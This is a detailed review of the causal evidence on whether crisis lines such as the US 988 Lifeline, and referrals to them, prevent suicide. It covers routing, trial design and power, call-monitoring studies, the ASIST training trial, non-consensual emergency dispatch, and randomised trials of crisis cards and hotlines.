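# Do crisis hotlines and automated referrals reduce suicide? The causal evidence and what it means for AI systems

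## How a crisis line could prevent a suicide, and how one could tell

A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service that anyone in emotional crisis can contact for immediate support from a trained person. The main one in the United States is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In July 2022 it replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which had used a ten-digit number since 2005. By March 2026, 988 had received about 23.3 million contacts, roughly two-thirds of them by phone, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF.

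Doctors, schools, news sites and search engines give out crisis line numbers when suicide comes up, and AI chatbots now do so automatically. Any message that points someone to a crisis line is a referral, whether it comes from a person or a machine. A referral can prevent a death only if contact with the line can prevent one. Whether contact does so is hard to establish, partly because suicide is rare even among people at serious risk and partly because the lines are open to everyone.

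### How 988 routes a call

988 is a network of more than 200 independent crisis centres. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), states, local governments and private organisations run the centres, and a federal agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), oversees the network through a nonprofit administrator. The people who answer are trained crisis counsellors, some of them volunteers. Their job, as the 988 Lifeline (2022) describes it, is to listen, understand what the caller is going through, and work out with the caller what might help.

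If someone is at imminent risk and gentler options have failed, the counsellor must start an emergency intervention, with or without the person's consent. This can mean sending police, an ambulance or a mobile crisis team. Many callers worry about this, but Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, describe such interventions as infrequent.

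A caller first hears a menu. Pressing 1 leads to the Veterans Crisis Line, a separate service of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and pressing 2 leads to counsellors who speak Spanish. Everyone else goes to a local centre. Since September 2024 the system has generally chosen that centre by the caller's approximate location. Before then it used the first six digits of the phone number, so someone who had moved but kept an old number could reach a centre in the wrong state.

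If nobody at the local centre answers within two minutes, the call moves to a national backup centre, though some states first try a second centre of their own. Texts and chats work in much the same way with a five-minute limit, but the system still routes texts by area code and chats by the zip code the person enters. The backup centres work only in English, so people who make contact in Spanish have no backup and wait until a Spanish-speaking counsellor is free.

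Backup counsellors can respond to the crisis itself, but they know less about the clinics and mobile teams near the caller. Officials therefore track the in-state answer rate, the share of a state's 988 calls that a centre in that state answers. The benchmark is 90%. In 2020, before 988 launched, rates ranged from 10% in Minnesota to 98% in Rhode Island, and only seven states met the benchmark (Purtle, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline 2020 In-State Answer Rates*). KFF reports that 26 states met it by May 2026, when the lowest rate was 62%, in the District of Columbia. A low in-state rate does not mean that the remaining calls went unanswered, since backup centres answer many of them.

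### From a referral to a death prevented

A crisis line can prevent a suicide only if a person at risk learns that the line exists, contacts it, gets an answer, and gets some help from the conversation. The person then has to survive a period in which they would have died without that contact. A referral affects only the first two steps, and the rest depend on the line.

Awareness of 988 has grown a great deal. In a national poll in June 2026, 74% of American adults had heard of it, according to Ipsos' *Americans overwhelmingly support 988 Lifeline funding* (2026). But the figures depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Aubel and colleagues found that only 26.5% of Californian adults had heard of "the 3-digit telephone line, 988" in November 2024, while a national survey that described the service before asking had already put awareness at 42% in June 2023.

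Far fewer people make contact. In the Ipsos poll, 6% of adults said they had ever contacted 988 in a crisis of their own. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 1.6% of the population used it in 2024, assuming an average of 1.5 contacts per user. Half of the adults in the Ipsos poll worried that 988 might send police to their location, and slightly more than half worried about a bill they could not pay. The people with the most to gain may be the most reluctant. In the survey behind *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, the odds of saying they would use 988 were about half as high for people with suicidal thoughts as for other respondents.

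Most people who call reach someone. GAO found that counsellors answered about 83% of calls in July 2022 and about 90% in September 2025, and that the average wait stayed under 40 seconds in every month between. Still, around 46,000 of the roughly 460,000 calls in September 2025 ended before anyone picked up. Service was worse for texts and chats at busy times, and in the worst month the average wait for a reply to a text was more than 12 minutes.

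The effect of the conversation itself is harder to observe. Crisis lines are based on the idea that an acute suicidal crisis often passes, so a counsellor who keeps someone safe through the worst hours, or connects them with treatment, may prevent a suicide rather than only delay it. In the Ipsos poll, three-quarters of the people who had contacted 988 said they received the help they needed. That is encouraging, but it is the users' own judgement, and a poll can reach only survivors.

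SAMHSA's long-term goal for 988 is to save lives, but its main measures of the line's capacity, as GAO lists them, are the number of contacts, the answer rate and the average time to answer. These are reasonable for a manager to track, but they are surrogate outcomes, meaning easily measured results that stand in for the one that matters, and they would be the same whether the line prevented thousands of deaths a year or none. SAMHSA also publishes the average length of conversations, which does not show whether a conversation helped.

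### What would have happened anyway

Whether a crisis line prevented a death depends on what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe that, and the obvious substitutes are misleading.

One substitute is to compare callers with people who did not call. Hannemann, Katz and colleagues, in *Suicide mortality and related behavior following calls to the Veterans Crisis Line*, followed 158,927 patients of the veterans' health system who first called that line between 2010 and 2015. Over the following year they died by suicide at a rate of 298 per 100,000, about twenty times the rate in the US population. Part of the gap comes from who these callers were (86.5% of them were men, and American men die by suicide at nearly four times the rate of women). Most of the rest presumably comes from the distress that led them to call. In *Use, Potential Use, and Awareness of the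 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, Purtle, McSorley and colleagues (2023) report a national survey from that year in which 6.0% of adults in serious psychological distress had used 988 for themselves, against 0.2% of adults with no distress. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and past treatment, but not for how bad a particular night was, because nobody recorded it.

Counting the callers who survive doesn't show whether a line works either. A rate of 298 per 100,000 means that 99.7% of those veterans did not die by suicide within the year, and a line with no effect could have the same survival rate. In 2024, according to CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*, 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide, 2.2 million attempted it, and 48,824 people died by suicide. That is one death for about every 290 adults who had serious thoughts. Most people at risk survive, and since few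 of them contact 988, most must survive without calling.

The veterans' suicide rate was highest just after the call, at an annualized 797 per 100,000 in the first month. The figures that Hannemann and colleagues give for six and twelve months imply that it fell to about 210 in the second half of the year. The line may have caused some of that fall, but people tend to call when things are at their worst, and on average they improve from there with or without help. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects every study that measures callers only before and after the call.

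### The trial that nobody has run

The standard remedy is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the service. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including whatever nobody recorded. *its2s*, a methods paper, calls such groups "exchangeable". A difference in deaths larger than chance would produce must then come from the service. This works only if most people stay in their assigned group and the researchers find out who died in both groups.

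For suicide, the trouble starts with the numbers. Suppose that access to a crisis line cuts suicides by 10%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size if it exists, and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is then approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

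Here $p_1$ is the risk of suicide during the trial without access and $p_2$ is the risk with it. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power.

The US suicide rate was 14.1 per 100,000 in 2023 and 13.7 in 2024, according to the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's summary *National Suicide Rate Remains Stable, Rates Decrease Across Most Racial Groups* (2026). At a rate of 14 per 100,000, $p_1$ is 0.00014, $p_2$ is 0.000126, and $n$ is just under 11 million people in each arm, followed for a year.

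A trial could instead recruit people in danger. At an assumed yearly suicide risk of 0.5%, the same formula gives about 300,000 people per arm. But the callers whom Hannemann and colleagues followed had a yearly risk of only about 0.3%, and at that level each arm would need about 500,000 people, for a total of a million. Recruiting people at higher risk reduces the number of participants a trial needs but hardly changes the number of deaths it needs, because its ability to detect an effect depends mainly on the deaths. In every version of the calculation, the arm without access has to record about 1,500 suicides, against about 1,340 in the other, before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

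Money could in principle solve that problem, but a national line also leaves no one to compare its users with. The VA Office of Research and Development's *Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF)*, the registry entry for a trial concerning the Veterans Crisis Line, states that a randomised trial of the line itself is not feasible "because it is nationally available to all Veterans and their families". To create a control group, researchers would have to block people in crisis from a line that everyone else can use, and it is hard to imagine an ethics board agreeing.

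Many lines are also anonymous, which makes it hard for researchers to learn what happened to callers. The protocol for a Dutch trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, gives anonymity as the reason the team could not track whether people later contacted the helpline, let alone whether they survived. No trial has randomised access to a national crisis line and counted deaths.

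### What researchers do instead

An encouragement trial avoids the problem of availability by randomising a prompt to use the service, while the service stays open to everyone. The veterans' trial used this design. It recruited 301 patients in psychiatric hospital after a suicidal crisis, none of whom reported using the Veterans Crisis Line in the previous year. One group had a single session in which a therapist discussed what stopped the patient from calling, and the patient then made a practice call with the therapist in the room. The comparison group received enhanced usual care.

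Suppose 30% of the prompted group later call, compared with 20% of the others, and the rate of suicide attempts is one percentage point lower in the prompted group. For every hundred people, the prompt led to ten more callers and one fewer person attempting suicide. Dividing one by ten gives the estimated effect of calling, a reduction of ten percentage points in the risk of an attempt. This estimate applies only to people who called because of the prompt, who may differ from those who would have called anyway.

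The calculation assumes that the prompt changes outcomes only by changing who calls. That assumption is hard to satisfy when the prompt is a conversation with a therapist, which might help by itself. The calculation also assumes that the prompt doesn't discourage anyone from calling.

This design dilutes the effect of calling, because only some people call as a result of the prompt. If a prompt persuades an extra tenth of the group to call, and calling cuts a person's risk of suicide by 10%, the risk in the whole group falls by only about 1%. Detecting that at a yearly risk of 0.5% would take about 31 million people per arm, so encouragement trials study calls or suicide attempts instead. At the same assumed risk, we would expect one or two suicides in a year across both arms of a trial of 301 people.

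Studies of deaths have to use whole populations, and the simplest design is an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a trend to the years before a change, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial on the method, defines the projected line as the counterfactual. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else shifted the outcome at the same time.

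The expected suicide rate can depend heavily on the earlier period used to predict it. The US rate rose from 10.8 per 100,000 in 2003 to 14.2 in 2018 and then levelled off, according to NCHS, the federal health statistics agency. A straight line through the 2003 and 2018 figures reaches about 15.6 in 2024, which would put the actual rate of 13.7 some 12% below expectation. Assuming the rate stayed at its 2018 level puts it less than 4% below. Both projections are crude, and a careful study would use monthly data and test several models, but the choice of earlier period can still decide the size of the estimated effect. Patel, Liu and Jena compared suicides after the launch of 988 with the number expected without it and found fewer than expected among adolescents and young adults. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, covered the study in April.

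The effect on the national suicide rate may also be small. Suppose the 1.6% of Americans who used 988 in 2024 had the same yearly suicide risk as callers to the Veterans Crisis Line. They would account for about a third of all US suicides, and a 10% cut in their risk would lower the national total by about 3%. Their true share is probably smaller, since 988 also serves people in much less danger. The economic and social forces that move suicide rates from year to year could easily hide a change of that size.

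Difference-in-differences deals with some of those forces by adding a comparison group. Researchers compare the change over time in places that a policy affected more with the change in places that it affected less. If suicides fall by two per 100,000 in the first group and by one in the second, the estimated effect is a fall of one per 100,000, because anything that lowered both rates equally cancels out. The two groups may start at different levels, but the design assumes that their rates would have moved in parallel without the policy. *Methodological Considerations for Use of Routine Health Information System Data*, a paper on evaluating malaria programmes, states the same assumption for any comparison between areas.

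Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, applied the method to 988. They compared states that had answered few of their own calls before the launch with states that had answered most of them, and found no detectable reduction in suicide deaths. Every state got the three-digit number in the same month, however, so the comparison can't detect any benefit the number brought equally to all of them.

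## What happens during a call

Researchers have listened in on calls, asked counsellors to fill in forms, and phoned callers a week or two later to learn what suicide rates can't show: what counsellors say and how callers change while they talk. About half of this work measures only short-term outcomes, such as changes in distress or suicidal thoughts during or just after a contact.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed evaluations published in English in peer-reviewed journals between 1990 and May 2018. It found 33 studies and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and neither compared people who talked to a counsellor with people who did not. The only study rated at low risk of bias followed older people in Hong Kong. Men who used a helpline there died by suicide at a rate of 86 per 100,000, compared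 with 33 per 100,000 among older men in general. The data were good, but people call because they are in trouble, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between veteran callers and the US population.

The newest review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), is more positive. It searched for studies of adults up to September 2025 and found nine on phone lines and seven on text-based services. It concludes that counsellors' calls and chats consistently reduce suicidal thoughts and distress, and calls the evidence "robust". But it did not assess the quality of the studies, only one of the nine phone studies was a randomised trial, and five of the nine were already in the older review.

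### What a counsellor should do

Besides listening and putting the caller at ease, a 988 counsellor has to judge the risk of suicide. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) describes the four parts of the model behind that judgement: a desire to die, an intent to act, the capability to do so, and "buffers" such as close ties to other people. Desire is common and does not signal imminent risk unless the caller also has both intent and capability, in which case the counsellor must act urgently. If the caller has intent or capability but not both, the buffers may determine whether the risk is imminent.

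This is a sensible checklist, but Drapeau (2024) knew of no research on whether its factors improve predictions of short-term risk. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau examined the policy for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers 988.

The counsellor and caller then work on the problem behind the crisis and agree on a plan for staying safe. The counsellor may also suggest treatment. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 adults who had called while suicidal in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 73% remembered making a plan for the hours after the call and 67% remembered making one for any future crisis. About half said the counsellor had pointed them to mental health services.

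Many callers don't follow that last suggestion. Hoffberg and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 654 callers, in which 42% had followed it about two weeks later. The figure was 77% among callers already in treatment and 26% among those who weren't.

### What monitors heard

Counsellors do not always follow these steps. The best evidence comes from silent monitoring, in which a researcher listens to a live call without taking part and scores what both people say. In a monitoring protocol from RAND, a US research organisation, the listener ticks each problem that comes up, whether the caller raised it or the counsellor asked about it.

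Mishara and colleagues monitored 1,431 calls to 1-800-SUICIDE, a forerunner of 988, in 2003 and 2004. Hoffberg and colleagues report that counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of the calls, and that 15.6% fell below minimum standards, for example because the counsellor showed no empathy or respect. In four calls, the counsellor told the caller to go ahead with suicide. The researchers twice had to start an emergency intervention themselves because the counsellor had not.

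Those calls are more than twenty years old. In 2014 Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines, some of which belonged to the national network that became 988. Counsellors at the network's centres asked about current suicidal thoughts, the most basic question, in 77% of calls, compared with 52% elsewhere. They asked about past attempts in 27%, compared with 10%. Membership seems to go with better practice, although the centres that joined may already have been better run.

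Experience matters too. In a study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec, callers' suicidal urgency rose in 5.4% of calls taken by people with more than 140 hours on the phones, and in 12.2% of calls taken by people with less. Whether the person answering was paid made no significant difference. According to *Study Report* (Fichter, 2024), a survey of close to 50 counsellors, US centres may hire counsellors without any educational requirement, so training on the job is often all they get. Some counsellors found that training inadequate.

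### How callers change by the end

On average, callers seem better at the end of a call than at the start. Mishara and colleagues found an overall improvement in the 1,431 American calls, although many of their measures did not change. In California, monitors judged that distress fell in an average of 43% of calls, ranging from 28% to 64% across centres. Two raters who scored 100 taped calls to an Australian children's helpline found a clear drop in suicidal thoughts, but 14% of the callers were still suicidal at the end.

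The Quebec researchers rated urgency on a seven-point scale, from thinking about suicide without a plan to having decided to act within 24 hours. Average urgency fell significantly, even though the rating stayed the same in 76% of calls. It fell in only 16% and rose in about 8%. Some of the unchanged callers presumably started near the bottom of the scale, with little room to improve.

None of these studies had a comparison group of people in similar distress who did not get to talk to anyone, so regression to the mean could account for some of the improvement. Researchers in Taiwan found that distress and suicidality fell across 63,696 callers, but this was also a before-and-after comparison, and a larger sample does not fix the problem.

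Hoffberg and colleagues found that many studies left out callers at imminent risk and were inconsistent about whom they invited to take part. Leaving out these callers is understandable, because nobody wants to run a questionnaire during an emergency, but they are the people whose deaths a hotline would be most likely to prevent.

In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls and reached 380 of them again within about three weeks. The caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality, which makes intent worth measuring. However, this does not prove that lowering intent during a call reduces later risk, because people with the most serious troubles would tend to score high both times.

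### The trial of counsellor training

One randomised trial avoids the problem of natural recovery, though it answers a narrower question. In *Impact of applied suicide intervention skills training*, Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) tested the ASIST course across the national network. They randomised when each centre received the training and used the centres still waiting as the comparison group. Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls between June 2008 and December 2009.

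Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). For example, if 30% of callers seemed less suicidal after talking to an untrained counsellor, about 43% would after talking to a trained one. The odds ratios for seeming less overwhelmed, more hopeful and less depressed were smaller, between 1.31 and 1.46.

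Callers in both groups rang at a low point, so regression to the mean can't explain a difference between them. This makes the trial the best evidence that the conversation itself has an effect. The trial doesn't measure how much a call helps compared with no call, because everyone in it got one. In principle, the untrained counsellors could have made callers worse while the trained ones had no effect. That seems unlikely given the other studies, but the trial can't rule it out.

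It is also unclear why the training worked. Trained counsellors more often explored callers' reasons for living and their mixed feelings about dying, but they were no more likely to show empathy or build rapport, according to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary by the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center. They also did not ask about suicide plans or past attempts more often, and both trained and untrained counsellors skipped these questions too often. Hoffberg and colleagues rated the trial at moderate risk of bias, better than almost every other study in their review, but its outcome is a listener's impression of how the caller sounded.

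The other randomised trial in the review is much weaker. Mishara and colleagues compared four programmes in Canada for people worried about a suicidal man who would not seek help himself. Relatives and friends reported fewer suicide attempts by the men after taking part, with no difference between the programmes. The trial had no control group without a programme, the researchers abandoned one arm because too few people joined, and many participants dropped out. Spahn and colleagues do not class it as a randomised trial. Other trials have tracked later suicide attempts among patients, but those trials test planned follow-up contact, not the calls that people in crisis make themselves.

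### What callers say afterwards

In their 2025 interviews, Gould and colleagues asked callers, "To what extent did the call stop you from killing yourself?" Of those callers, 69.6% answered "a lot" and 18.5% "a little", for a total of 88.1%. Another 10.1% said they had not been at risk of acting. Nearly 98% said the call had helped them.

Differences between callers who were interviewed and those who weren't could have biased the result. Counsellors at twelve centres asked 1,169 callers for permission to pass on their details, and 900 agreed. The researchers picked 642 of these at random, found that 22 were ineligible, and interviewed 437, on average about 13 days after the call. Each interviewee received $50. In the worst case, everyone who refused or could not be reached would have given the call no credit. Even then, just under half of the callers approached would have credited it with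 stopping them, so refusals alone can't explain the result.

A bigger gap comes from callers whom counsellors never asked for an interview. Counsellors waited until the end of the call to ask, which excluded anyone who hung up in anger or despair. They did not ask callers who needed emergency services, and they may have avoided asking others whose calls went badly. The interviews also missed any callers who had died.

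The greatest difficulty is interpreting callers' statements that the call stopped them from killing themselves. Callers can truthfully say that a conversation helped, but they cannot know what would have happened without it. Although 88% said the call had stopped them, about 48% said in the same interviews that they had been less than "somewhat likely" to act on their suicidal thoughts. At least a third of callers must have said both, which suggests that many did not mean the first statement literally.

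Taking the 88% figure literally also implies an implausible number of prevented suicides. In their 2016 paper, Gould and colleagues put the network's volume at about a million callers a year, a quarter of them suicidal. If 88% of those 250,000 people would otherwise have died, the line was preventing about 220,000 suicides a year, more than four times the number the country recorded in 2024. The figure is better read as a strong expression of how much callers valued the call.

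By the time of the interview, 40.8% of these callers had thought about killing themselves again. This was more common among those who had been most likely to act and those already in treatment. Having a safety plan made no significant difference to whether the thoughts came back. A plan may still have helped people cope with the thoughts, which is its purpose, but the interviewers did not measure that. Callers who rated their counsellor highly were less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. This fits the ASIST result, but people who had recovered may also have remembered the call more favourably.

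SAMHSA paid for this research through Vibrant, where one of the authors works. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to want independent researchers to ask the same questions. An independent study of veterans asked similar ones. Gould and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues interviewed 155 users of the Veterans Crisis Line, and that nearly 83% of those who had been suicidal said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves.

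### Text and chat

Hoffberg and colleagues found only three studies of chat that reported outcomes, and none of text messages. Researchers have since published several more studies, mostly from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. In a survey completed by 13,130 users of the US network's chat service, two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and 45% said they felt less suicidal by the end. At Crisis Text Line, a separate American service, nearly 90% of texters who answered a survey found the conversation helpful, and nearly half of those who were suicidal said they felt less so.

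These figures are lower than the 98% of callers who said the call helped, but the comparison is biased against chat. Chat and text users filled in automated surveys, while callers talked to a friendly interviewer, and people may well be more willing to tell a computer that they were disappointed. The text survey also included people who were not suicidal.

Ratings of the conversations themselves are less favourable. Mokkenstorm and colleagues analysed 526 chats with a Dutch suicide prevention service, but could judge only 189 for whether the user became less torn between living and dying. They rated 18 of these users as improved, 15 as worse and 156 as unchanged. Raters also thought that a fifth of all users seemed to feel better at the end and a third did not.

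The same Dutch service has tested whether training helps. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, note that effects in earlier helpline studies were generally small and that many users did not respond. They trained some counsellors in motivational interviewing, a technique for helping people find their own reasons to change, and studied 756 users. Users reported improvement whether or not their counsellor had been trained, with no significant difference between the two groups. The researchers did not assign the training at random, so their finding doesn't overturn the ASIST result. But it suggests that the kind of training matters, or that skills learned for speech carry over poorly to typing.

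### Sending help without consent

A call can also end with police or an ambulance going to the caller, with or without the caller's agreement. The operator has long said that fewer than 2% of calls lead to emergency services. The data behind that claim, which Drapeau published in 2024, support it reasonably well.

| Centres reporting to the operator | Period | Calls answered | Any dispatch | Dispatch without consent |
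|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local centres that chose to report | October 2019 to September 2023 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| National backup centres | June 2019 to September 2023 | 1,155,584 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 163 centres in 44 states and three territories | April to September 2021 | 557,567 | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The last column leaves out cases in which responders could not find the person, because the records don't show whether that person had agreed. Including all of them would raise the first figure from 0.8% to 1.1%. Drapeau also acknowledges that centres define imminent risk differently, that some sent in conflicting reports for the same month, and that the number of local centres reporting fell from 92 to 20. If the 0.7% rate still holds, about 2,900 of the roughly 414,000 calls that counsellors answered in September 2025 led to dispatches without consent.

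Counsellors send emergency services in far more than 2% of calls from people who are seriously suicidal. Gould and colleagues (2016) asked 132 counsellors at eight centres to report on 491 calls from people they had judged to be at imminent risk. Most callers cooperated in some way, with 44% taking a step of their own to reduce the danger, such as making a safety plan, and 29% agreeing to a follow-up call. In 39% of calls, counsellors said the risk fell enough that emergency services weren't needed. They sent emergency services without the caller's consent in 24.6% of calls and with it in 19.1%.

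The outcome also depends on who answers. In that study, volunteers had 2.3 times the odds that paid staff had of intervening without consent, and counsellors who worked more hours did so less often. The centre matters even more. In 2007 data from four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect different callers, but a seventeenfold difference in danger seems unlikely.

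Critics of 988 want it to stop intervening without callers' consent. *The Problem with 988*, a report by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, argues that these interventions can lead to police violence, forced hospitalisation and lasting trauma, and that Black, LGBTQ+, disabled and poor people face the greatest danger. The report was partly funded by Trans Lifeline, a peer hotline for transgender people. It objects that 988 advertises itself as private and confidential without warning people that it may intervene without consent, and says officials refused requests for data on how often this happens and what follows. The report draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. It documents serious harm to some of them, but a sample like this can't show how common the harm is.

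The operators accept part of this, and their policy warns that involuntary interventions can be traumatic and stigmatising and can deter people from seeking help again. They defend keeping these interventions largely by pointing to earlier calls in which counsellors did too little. In 33 of the calls that Mishara and colleagues monitored in 2003 and 2004, a suicide attempt was already in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in six of these calls. In another eight, the callers changed their minds, and the other 19 ended with no sign that the danger had lessened. The network wrote its imminent-risk policy in response. In the 2016 study, counsellors sent emergency services in about 77% of calls with an attempt in progress.

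The critics' proposal to end all such interventions is hardest to defend when an attempt is in progress. Their argument is stronger when the counsellor is predicting what a caller will do next, because nobody has shown that counsellors predict this well. The variation between centres also suggests that they don't all use the same threshold. Drapeau's data end at the dispatch, so they don't show how many people responders took to hospital against their will, how many they hurt, or how many would have died if nobody had come.

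Many more people fear an intervention than experience one. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults by Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to hospital against their will, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Some of these people may decide not to call when they need help, and studies of callers would not include them.

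## Randomised trials of telephone access and follow-up

A trial that randomises access to a phone line compares everyone who got the number with everyone who didn't, so its results include people who chose not to call. Researchers can't randomise access to a national line, but a hospital can set up its own line and give the number to only some of its patients, as researchers in Britain and France have done. Other researchers have studied steps before or after a call, such as a practice session beforehand or letters afterwards.

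Most of these studies recruited patients after self-harm (hurting oneself on purpose, with or without intending to die). Owens, Horrocks and House reviewed 90 studies in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* and found that a median of 16% of patients harmed themselves again within a year and survived, while 2% died. A trial of several hundred patients can therefore detect a large effect on repeat self-harm, but it provides almost no evidence about effects on deaths.

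### Cards with a number to call

The first "green card" trial, published in 1993, gave patients who had harmed themselves for the first time quick access to on-call trainee psychiatrists. Morgan and Jones, in *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm*, reported significantly less "actual or seriously threatened" self-harm in this group after a year, and less use of medical and psychiatric services. But this outcome combines acts with threats. A patient who can phone a psychiatrist may have less need to go to hospital and threaten self-harm, so threats could fall even if patients harmed themselves just as often.

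In a 1995 trial, Cotgrove and colleagues gave adolescents green cards that let them return to a hospital ward on demand if they felt suicidal. The cards didn't offer a phone line. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that among the 105 participants, 6.4% of those with the card harmed themselves again within a year, compared with 12.1% of those without it, or only about ten patients in total. The odds ratio was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 2.04), so the card could have prevented most repeat episodes or doubled the odds of one.

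The largest green card trial, *Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients* (Evans, Morgan and colleagues, 1999), tested a phone line. It randomised 827 patients admitted to hospital after self-harm. All received the usual treatment, and 417 also received a card that let them phone an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for six months. By the end of that period, the odds of repeat self-harm were 1.20 times as high in the card group as in the control group (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.75). First-time patients seemed to do better with the card, but the researchers called any conclusion about subgroups speculative.

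That apparent benefit had mostly disappeared by the end of the year. Among first-time patients, 13.6% of those with the card and 15.0% of those without it had returned to hospital after harming themselves again, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among patients with a history of self-harm, the figures were 30.9% and 22.5%, so the card may have done harm, though chance could explain that difference too. Across all patients, the figures were 21.6% with the card and 18.8% without it.

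Only 70 of the 417 patients with a card used it to phone, most of them just once. About half of these callers harmed themselves again within the year, compared with about one in six of the others, and they made up more than a third of the patients in the card group who repeated self-harm. Because the callers were the patients in most trouble, low use of the card was less likely than usual to hide any benefit of calling.

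Suppose the calls stopped a third of the callers who would otherwise have repeated. Without the line, about 51 of the 70 callers would have repeated instead of 34, and the rate in the whole card group would have been about 26%. But the rate in the comparison group, which did not have the line, was 19%. A benefit that large is hard to reconcile with the trial, but a smaller one is possible.

The trial may also understate what a good crisis line can do. Patients reached a junior hospital doctor, who may have had little training in handling a crisis by phone. Both groups could already call Samaritans, a British crisis line, so the trial measured the benefit of adding a second line.

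In *Effectiveness of telephone-delivered interventions following suicide attempts*, Noh, Park and Oh pooled two studies of crisis cards and, separately, three studies in which staff phoned patients after a suicide attempt. The cards did not significantly reduce repeat self-harm, and the calls did not significantly reduce further attempts or suicides. Each analysis included too few studies to show with much confidence whether the intervention works.

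### A hotline for half the patients

*The impact of a telephone hotline on suicide attempts and self-injurious behaviors* (Buronfosse, Robin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of a staffed hotline. The trial randomised 315 patients at nine French psychiatric centres. All had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and, often, repeated self-harm. For a year, 162 of them had the number of a 24-hour hotline answered by seven psychologists trained in dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches skills for managing intense distress. Both groups continued to see a psychiatrist monthly and a psychologist weekly.

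Patients with the hotline made an average of 0.41 suicide attempts over the year, compared with 1.18 in the other group. Similar shares of the two groups made at least one attempt (28.9% and 30.6%), so the difference came almost entirely from repeat attempts. The averages imply that 28 patients in the hotline group made about 40 attempts, while 26 patients in the comparison group made about 100.

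Perhaps a hotline does little to prevent a first attempt but helps prevent repeat attempts. Alternatively, a few patients who made many attempts may have ended up in the comparison group by chance. A few patients can greatly change a group's average. For self-injury without intent to die, the comparison group averaged 9.5 episodes and the hotline group 0.9, but the comparison group's standard deviation was 30, so a small number of patients must have accounted for much of its total.

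The researchers also lost contact with 42% of the patients and analysed only those they could follow. The counts came from daily logs kept by the patients, who knew whether they had the hotline. Hospital admissions and emergency visits did not differ significantly between the groups. One patient in each group died by suicide. The result is promising enough to justify a second trial with better follow-up, but it concerns a specialist service for patients already in treatment, which is very different from 988.

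Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, found a similar pattern with a much simpler intervention. They randomised 804 Australian patients treated in hospital for self-harm and sent one group nine automated text messages. That group had 22% fewer repeat episodes, but the time to a first repeat did not differ between the groups. Finding this pattern in two trials makes it somewhat more believable that contact mainly helps people who would otherwise harm themselves many times.

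### Practising the call

The researchers ran the veterans' trial of Crisis Line Facilitation, the session that ends with a practice call, because use of the Veterans Crisis Line was low. In their earlier small survey of veterans in hospital after a recent suicidal crisis, fewer than half had ever used the line.

According to the registry entry, the VA Office of Research and Development's *Facilitating Use of the Veterans Crisis Line in High-Risk Patients*, the team planned to interview the 301 patients after three, six and twelve months. The main outcome was how often patients said they had contacted the line, and suicidal behaviour was a secondary outcome. The team also planned to test whether greater use of the line explained any change in suicidal behaviour.

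The trial ended in December 2019, but the registry entry gives no results for either outcome. *Developing and Testing Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF) to Encourage Help-Seeking in Adults* (Ilgen, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) covers the development of the session. The trial therefore doesn't yet show whether a practice call leads people to use the line.

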